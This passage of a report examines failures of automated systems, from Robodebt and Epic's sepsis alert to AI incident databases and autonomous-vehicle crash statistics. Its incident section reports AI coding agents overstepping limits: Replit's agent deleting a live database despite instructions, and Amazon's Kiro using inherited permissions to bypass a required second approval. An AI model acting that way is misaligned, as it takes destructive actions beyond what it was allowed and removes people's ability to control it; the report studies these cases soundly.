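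| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | No claim | $100 |
| Invented overpayment | None | $450 |

She received exactly what she was entitled to. But averaging makes it look as though she earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, so over 13 fortnights the scheme would calculate a debt of $5,850. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If a man earns nothing one fortnight and $200 the next, his benefit should fall by $50 every second fortnight, but his average pay of $100 would not reduce it.

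The department used computers to compare tax records with the income people had reported and to ask people to explain any difference. If they did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the department used the average. The people accused therefore had to catch the system's errors themselves, often several years after the event. Staff had previously obtained records from employers in many such cases.

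In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. A class action later established that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

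### Why data faults surface late

Interviews with developers help explain why such faults can last for years. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who built AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem causes further problems later, and 45 per cent had experienced two or more in a project.

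Some cascades took two or three years to appear. One team trained an eye disease detection model on very clean images, and it failed in use when images had specks of dust on them. Another team predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers rejected the locations. The team then learned that its data was missing most past attacks.

Developers mostly checked the accuracy of the whole system, which did not show them where an error began. They also gained more prestige and better jobs from building models than from improving data. The interviews are good evidence of how cascades happen but not of how common they are, because the researchers found participants partly through personal and professional contacts. The 92 per cent is a share of interviewees, not of AI projects.

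Newer interviews describe similar problems in the car industry. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of error from interviews with 20 experts. Some errors occurred because instructions were unclear, for example about whether labellers should mark a pedestrian on a scooter. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), based on interviews with 16 practitioners, reports that a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct, because nobody was responsible for the whole chain.

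One of those practitioners worked with crash records collected by cars. The worst crashes destroyed the recording equipment, so a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most serious tenth, which the practitioner said accounted for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. The team would need another source, such as police reports, to find this gap.

A data scientist interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) set quality thresholds for incoming data, which revealed mistakes sooner than a drop in the model's performance did. Gopinath and colleagues describe a team that used its own model to find wrong labels. This is much faster than checking by hand, but a model trained on similar labels may miss errors it has learned to repeat.

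### Whether the data was to blame

Some critics of MiDAS and Robodebt blame legal and managerial failures, and see the data only as the means by which those failures caused harm. Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, according to the University of Michigan (2024). On this view, financial pressure gave the agency reason to pursue claimants and little reason to look for mistakes in its own favour. The agency then accused people by computer without giving them a fair chance to reply.

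Officials went ahead with Robodebt, which promised large savings, even though government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on income averaging alone. The flaw was also simple enough to find by hand calculation. Officials would have learned little from a data audit that they could not already have known, and an audit would have helped only if someone with authority had then stopped the scheme.

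The data fault still mattered. If the tax records had shown actual fortnightly pay, the same managers could not have produced a debt for someone who had correctly claimed benefits for half the year. The false debts would not have occurred without both the averaging and the decision to rely on it. The managerial fault best explains why the scheme started despite the advice and continued despite complaints, while the averaging explains which people received false debts.

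The managerial explanation fits the health-cost program less well. Nobody seems to have ignored a legal warning or wanted to deny help to sicker patients, and the manufacturer worked with the researchers after they found the problem. Cost was convenient because the health system already recorded it. A better label could correct most of that fault, but a welfare agency would also need staff who must check each debt before collecting it and have the power to cancel it.

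## Medical systems retested in hospitals

A hospital can test a finished medical system by comparing its output with what happened to the hospital's own patients. Some systems that scored well in their developers' tests did much worse in these tests.

### How external validation works

In an external validation, researchers test a finished model on data from a hospital and a period that were not used to build it. They decide how to establish which patients had the disease, preferably without relying on the model, and which of the model's outputs to count. A warning that arrives after doctors have begun treatment should not count as a success.

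The table shows an invented test of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients who trigger an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are for sick patients, here 40 of 135, or about 30 per cent.

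Positive predictive value falls when the disease is rarer, as it does for alarms about rare hazards on the road. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, and the alert still sounded for 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others, its positive predictive value would be about 7 per cent.

Most models produce a score, and each hospital chooses the threshold at which the alert sounds. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and a model with an AUC of 0.63 would rank 29,925 of them correctly. AUC is useful for comparing hospitals because it does not depend on how common the disease is, but it does not show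 how many false alerts staff will get.

### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic is a US company whose electronic records cover about half of the country's patients. It developed a sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

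At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33 per cent and its positive predictive value 12 per cent, so staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Reassessing patients at every high score would have taken 109 assessments to find each case that began within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation.

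Doctors often recognised sepsis without the alert, and about 60 per cent of the patients it missed still received antibiotics in time. The alert did flag 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. These figures imply that about 870 patients with sepsis went without timely treatment, of whom the alert flagged about 21 per cent. This was some benefit, but only one in 38 of the hospital stays it flagged involved such a patient.

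### Why Epic's own figure was higher

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors noticed, at the time they noticed it. These labels were a proxy for sepsis, as medical cost was for illness.

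The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. The drop in AUC therefore reflects both a stricter test and a new hospital, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms (Fierce Healthcare). Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but it would also have missed at least as many sepsis cases. Changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC above 0.63,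 because AUC covers every threshold.

Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Such comparisons can mislead if an alert changes who gets the diagnosis. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die in the year before a hospital introduces an alert. The next year doctors look harder and also diagnose 50 people with mild sepsis, two of whom die. Even if the alert saves nobody, the death rate falls from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent.

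### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Researchers at Michigan later examined when the model's scores rose, using the records of about 77,000 adults. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results, which depend on the scores they counted:

- **All scores during the stay:** the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time.
- **Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis:** 62 per cent.
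- **Scores before a doctor ordered a blood culture:** 53 per cent, which is close to chance.

A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection. The researchers think the model was picking up signs of that suspicion in the records, such as tests and treatments. This resembles data leakage, except that the information is available when the model runs. But it is available only because a doctor has already done the work the model was supposed to help with.

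An alert of this kind can seem reliable to doctors because it often matches their own judgment. If they take the match as independent confirmation, they may also trust the absence of an alert, which is dangerous in cases they have not noticed themselves.

### The revised model and silent trials

Epic released a second version in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past records, which they could not do with the first version's fixed formula. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

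*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

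However, the new version's alerts were live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis. Some patients could therefore have been counted as having sepsis partly because of an alert that seemed to predict it. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis was no more common than before and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

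A *silent trial* avoids this problem by running the model on live patient data while hiding its scores from hospital staff. The model's mistakes therefore can't affect anyone's care, and the test includes late results and missing measurements. Two groups in the Boston area have tested the new version this way. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine.

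| Test of the revised model | Adjusted to local records | AUC per visit | AUC per score | Positive predictive value per visit, at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% |

The two AUC columns differ because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 288 in a three-day stay, while researchers who analyse visits keep only one score for each, usually the highest. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes the model look more accurate than it is. In their own per-visit analysis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and left out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. At Tufts, there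 were six false alerts for every true one when the researchers counted visits and 24 when they counted individual scores, which is closer to what a nurse would experience.

Mass General Brigham trained the model on its own records and Tufts did not, which may explain part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.62. But the two groups calculated the figure differently, so the comparison does not show how much local training helps.

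The results also depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 per cent and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used in training, the AUC did not fall when the researchers left out scores that came after an order for cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they left out scores after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors also use when they suspect sepsis. The new version is clearly better than the old one, but some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may still come from doctors' own suspicions.

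In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. An alert that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 per cent of the total.

### COVID-19 imaging models

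In 2020, researchers rushed to build programs that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers released between January and early October of that year and found 2,212. Of these, 415 seemed relevant from their titles and abstracts, 319 remained after a full reading, and 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. None of the 61 presented a model ready for use with patients.

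Most of the 61 teams tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of those had unknowingly used images from its own training set. This can easily happen with what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The makers of one popular dataset combined several others without realising that one of them already contained another. A developer could train on one dataset and test on a second without knowing that the two share many images.

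In other datasets, the COVID-19 patients were adults and the comparison patients were children. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia X-rays whose patients were all between one and five years old, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the X-rays. Software could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, and could identify COVID-19 cases with an AUC of 0.68.

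Even images from a single hospital can contain such shortcuts. Staff usually take X-rays from behind the patient, but often take them from the front when the patient is too sick to stand. A model may then learn to associate the front view with severe disease.

The reviewers rejected 258 papers at the last stage because of poor documentation. Some of the models in them may have been sound, so the review does not show that all the models would have failed. The reviewers also did not look for harm to patients. Their findings describe rushed research from the first months of a pandemic and are a poor guide to the products hospitals buy now.

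The gap between research and ordinary care has outlasted the pandemic. *Transforming sepsis management*, a later review of AI for sepsis, describes models that were highly accurate in research but inconsistent in practice, because hospitals differ in their patients, care and data quality. Dutta and colleagues note that researchers have reported thousands of sepsis models, but that relatively few studies have shown any effect on patients.

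### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model that reads images accurately can still fail in a clinic. Google developed software that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Thailand seemed a good place to use it because nurses there sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, and the results could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

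For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics where Google had installed the system. To guard against wrong answers, the software was designed to reject photographs below a certain quality. But some clinics had poor lighting and could not reliably take photographs that met this standard. NZ Optics also describes slow internet connections and patients who had to come back on another day.

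A laboratory test that includes only usable photographs cannot reveal this problem. Suppose the software rejects 20 photographs in 100 and is right about 95 per cent of the rest. Its accuracy is 95 per cent by the usual measure, but only 76 of the 100 patients get a correct answer. The 20 whose photographs were rejected may have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes are healthy. If some of them cannot afford the journey or the time off work, the system could leave them worse off than the slow service did.

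Google could have accepted poorer photographs, but the software would then probably have made more mistakes. Better lighting or cameras would avoid that trade-off. Having a nurse or remote specialist judge rejected photographs that a person could still read would also avoid it, although the nurses' skill at this varied.

Fieldwork at eleven clinics can explain how a system fails, but not how often it would fail elsewhere. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the software assessed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme and was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7 per cent of cases. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. This accuracy is compatible with the problems found in the fieldwork, which concerned what it took to get an answer from the software.

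### Recalls and injury reports

The FDA clears nearly all AI medical devices through a route called 510(k), which does not require companies to test devices prospectively on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

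The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4 per cent of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10 per cent of those without it would be. The researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

This does not prove that validation prevents recalls. The researchers did not adjust for how many units of each device were in use, and faults are more likely to surface in widely used devices. That could also help explain why companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. A recall can also be a sign that a company looks for faults and admits them. Companies may fix other software faults through updates not labelled as recalls, so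 the true number of faults is probably higher than the recalls suggest. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 authorised devices, also found that recalls were more likely when information about clinical studies was missing. The two studies must have covered many of the same devices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate. The second study also estimated that devices with problems of incorrect use had a recall rate about 3.3 times as high, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7. If that link is real, some recalls concern how people and devices work together and not the software alone.

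Injury reports are harder to interpret. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) investigated devices including TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Its maker, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events.

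The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that AI caused any of the events. Surgeons may have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems, either of which could raise the number of reports without any change in the risk. An investigator would need to know how many operations used each version and, for each injury, what the screen showed and where the instrument actually was.

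### A trial that confirmed a benefit

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, by contrast, tested AI in ordinary use and found a benefit. It randomly assigned about 53,000 women to standard reading of their mammograms and about 53,000 to reading with AI support. The detection rate was higher with AI, equivalent to about 74 more cancers found.

A retest of old records could not have produced this result, because it would have shown what the software marked but not whether radiologists would have acted on it. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that a difference between the two groups of women explains the gain. But finding more cancers does not by itself show that fewer women will die.

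Eye-screening software has also done well outside Thailand. Retinal Physician describes an independent evaluation of 20,258 consecutive screening episodes in England. It found that software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. People would still check every case the software marked as diseased and a random 10 per cent of those it marked as healthy.

### Monitoring after installation

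The 10 per cent check is a form of *local monitoring*, in which a hospital keeps measuring a system's performance after adopting it. Without the check, the programme would have no direct way to find disease that the software missed. But checking a small sample finds rare errors slowly. If the software wrongly clears one patient in 1,000 at a clinic that screens 10,000 healthy-looking patients a year, it will miss about ten cases a year, and the check will find only one of them on average.

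The first step in monitoring is setting the threshold. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases with the revised Epic model, the hospital at Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while the Emory hospitals in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

Hospitals also have to decide how often an alert may repeat. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing strategies, such as blocking further alerts for eight hours after the first, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at Tufts, the AUC per score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms blocked later alerts when sepsis was about to begin. Hospitals should therefore test the silencing rule together with the model.

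Once staff act on the alerts, accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose 25 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without prompt treatment, and treatment prevents it in ten of them. Only 15 alerts will then look correct, and the positive predictive value will fall from 25 to 15 per cent because the alert is working. Switching the alert off for that reason would be a mistake. It would help to track deaths and time to treatment as well, ideally comparing them with those in wards that do not yet have the alert.

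A decline in the model's accuracy is hardest to detect at small hospitals. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the accuracy every week for about 24 weeks and detected no decline. Their nine hospitals together had about 240 sepsis cases a week, but the two smallest had only about four between them. If sensitivity at those two fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the alert would catch about one fewer patient a week, which staff could easily attribute to chance. Hospitals of that size would have to pool their results with others to notice the decline in time.

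## Collections of incident reports and crash statistics

A single accident or hospital reveals only a few failures, so researchers also collect reports from many places and look for patterns. Regulators and companies use some of these collections to compare crash rates, but most collections lack the information needed for that comparison.

### Sheridan and Nadler's review

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006), written for NASA, summarises failures in aviation, other transport, industrial plants and elsewhere. The abstract gives the total as 37 accidents, but the table lists 38 events. Some had little to do with automation, such as the confusing Florida ballot paper of 2000.

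The summaries came from published accounts. The table shows which of four causes applied to each event: the design of hardware and software, procedures, management, or training. One author judged which causes applied, and no second person checked. The 38 events have almost two causes each on average (74 in total), and 29 have at least two. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident has all four.

Sheridan and Nadler concluded that almost none of the failures were random. They blamed poor design of how people and machines worked together, and thought the failures were preventable. The cases support this, but the way they chose and sorted the cases made the conclusion likely. They looked for failures in how people and automation interacted, so they were unlikely to include a failure caused by a worn-out part, and none of their four categories was for random failures.

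The review is more convincing as evidence that the same failure recurs. In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 were busy with a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. The aircraft descended into the Everglades. About two decades later, an Airbus A300 slowed to almost 40 knots below its set speed and stalled off the Florida coast because its crew believed the automation was still controlling the speed. The Asiana crew made much the same mistake in San Francisco in 2013.

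### 695 incidents with AI agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws more systematically on two public databases that collect news reports of harm and controversy involving AI, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. These held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, searched for 98 products they considered agents, for an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". They read the sources behind 950 records and kept 695 in which an agent had failed someone who used or encountered it. Their definition of an agent was broad and included chatbots and voice assistants.

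Two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than 16 times, ending with 12 failure modes. They then coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement on the failure modes was between 0.74 and 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, although people who had not helped to write the definitions might have agreed less.

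They also coded each incident as low or high autonomy. At low autonomy, a person is involved in each of the agent's actions, as in a chat. At high autonomy, the agent acts on its own decisions while the person delegates, approves or watches. An incident can have several failure modes, so the numbers in the table total more than 695.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
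|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People did not know they were dealing with AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People could not tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user could not see what the agent was doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent did more than the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
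| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or reach a person did not work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moved away from its purpose over time | 43 | 13 |
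| Overextended authority | The agent used old permissions for new purposes | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People came to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy but took different forms. An undetected failure at low autonomy might be a report with invented references, like the one Deloitte sold to an Australian government department for A$440,000. At high autonomy, an agent made by Lovable wrote a reversed access check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

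Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure but not whether it occurs. Their evidence does not support such a strong claim, because a failure that occurs at both low and high autonomy can still be much rarer, or easier to reverse, at one of them. About 65 per cent of the incidents were at low autonomy, so the researchers developed their categories mostly from those. They accept that this partly explains why the high-autonomy incidents required no new categories. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products rather than from autonomy.

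### Replit and Kiro

Two of the incidents show why a rule that limits an agent may not work. In July 2025, a company founder repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes. The agent deleted the founder's live company database anyway, and the founder learned of it only afterwards.

The ban on changes was just another instruction the founder had typed, which can influence what an agent does but cannot make an action impossible. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the live database, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

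Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems. In December 2025, an engineer assigned Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass the second approval. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Most of the people affected had never used the agent and could not have stopped it. Amazon later tightened its review requirements.

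In both cases, nobody had a chance to approve or reject the decision that did the damage. This was a failure of shared control, and it could have happened even if the founder and the engineer were paying attention. Wang and colleagues describe no faulty data in either case. Better validation might have helped, because a trial with the same permissions on a copy of the system could have exposed both weaknesses. But news reports rarely contain enough evidence to establish what a company tested.

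In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models reached real outside systems partly because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet.

### What the databases leave out

Incident collections show that a failure can happen and what forms it takes, but not how common it is. The Replit incident, for example, does not show how many times agents obeyed an instruction to leave a database alone. Such counts could come from companies' usage logs, but the incident databases do not contain them.

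The databases also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared records with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. The first database therefore held 37.5 per cent of the incidents in the second. If it holds the same share of all such incidents, there were about 53 in total, and the two databases, with 30 between them, would have missed about 23.

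This estimate is very rough because it rests on so few records. It is also probably too low, because both databases rely on news reports and so are likely to include the same widely reported incidents and miss failures that companies fix without telling anyone.

The search missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not selected, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the databases contained about 230 qualifying incidents in addition to the 695. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of failure modes is more complete than the counts.

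Estimates of how often a known failure occurs can vary widely. In 2000, a woman who had just given birth died after a hospital pump gave her four times the lethal dose of morphine. Sheridan and Nadler cite estimates that programming errors with such pumps had killed between 65 and 650 people.

These collections also cannot show which cause is most common, or whether failures of shared control outnumber failures of data. Boundary violations are the most frequent failure mode in the Carnegie Mellon study, but an agent that buys eggs without permission makes a better news story than one that produces a wrong figure unnoticed. The researchers also excluded incidents that arose only from corporate data practices or disputes over training data.

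### What US carmakers have to report

NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids some of these problems because companies have a legal duty to report. For partial automation, it covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Since June 2025, companies have had to report such a crash within five days of learning of it.

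A company can report only the crashes it knows about, and companies differ greatly in how they find out. The NTSB examined reports of crashes involving partial automation from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439 of them, about 85 per cent, and no other carmaker filed more than 99. Tesla based 83 per cent of its reports on data its cars sent automatically.

Ford filed 35 reports in the same period, and most of those with a known source came from drivers or their representatives. It learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the one in Philadelphia from NTSB investigators after about a month. Ford's cars sent the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag had deployed. The car in Philadelphia started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the crash, but the data that reached Ford did not show whether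 BlueCruise had been on.

The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably does not show the full extent of crashes involving partial automation. Carmakers other than Tesla also sell many cars with these systems. Among 2023 models from nine of them, 54 per cent had adaptive cruise control and could keep themselves in the centre of a lane.

An invented example shows how a carmaker that detects more of its crashes can look more dangerous.

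| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the automation on | 100 million | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting rules | 100 | 200 |
| Share of these crashes the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Crashes reported | 90 | 20 |

Maker A's cars crash half as often as Maker B's, but anyone who relies on the reports will think Maker A's crash 4.5 times as often. Adjusting for mileage would not correct this, because both fleets drove the same distance. A carmaker that improves its crash detection will also seem less safe, which gives carmakers a reason not to improve it.

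This does not show that Tesla's systems are safer than the reports suggest. Tesla owners may use them for more miles, or the systems may perform worse, and the reports cannot be used to determine how much each contributes. In 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require that new cars with partial automation automatically notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. That would make the counts more comparable, but calculating crash rates would also require the number of miles driven with automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make companies report that mileage, and NHTSA has not done so.

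### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated, but comparing that rate with human drivers' is still difficult. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months, but many of the crashes companies report are trivial. According to Waymo, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph in 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects. People rarely report such minor contact to the police.

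IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an attempt to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers. Researchers reviewed 736 reports of crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 in which the automation was on, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles.

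The table compares these results with Waymo's own figures, all in crashes per million miles. The rates for the IIHS study come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

| Type of crash | Waymo miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably reportable to police (IIHS) | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
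| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 220.6 million | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Waymo has since extended its figures, which ran to March 2026, to the end of June 2026. They now cover 271.3 million miles, and Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, which is again 82 per cent fewer. Waymo's researchers have published their method and an early comparison, at 7.1 million miles, in peer-reviewed journals, but the company calculates the updates itself.

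The IIHS result is useful because the researchers do not work for Waymo, although they relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. They also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, but errors in those judgements are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes in 50 million miles. The gap would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice the number they counted.

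The IIHS study found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The study's conclusions apply only to Waymo. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but neither published its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and traffic data for the counties where it operates, excluding motorways. It then makes two adjustments that raise the crash rate for human drivers.

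One correction is for injury crashes that people never report. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32 per cent go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. The true share in these cities may differ. Without any correction, the human rate would be about 2.66 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 73 per cent lower.

The other adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight in its centre, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their city-wide average is 3.5. For a taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the benchmark should be 6.5. If the fleet's rate is 3.5, it matches the city-wide average but is 46 per cent below the adjusted benchmark.

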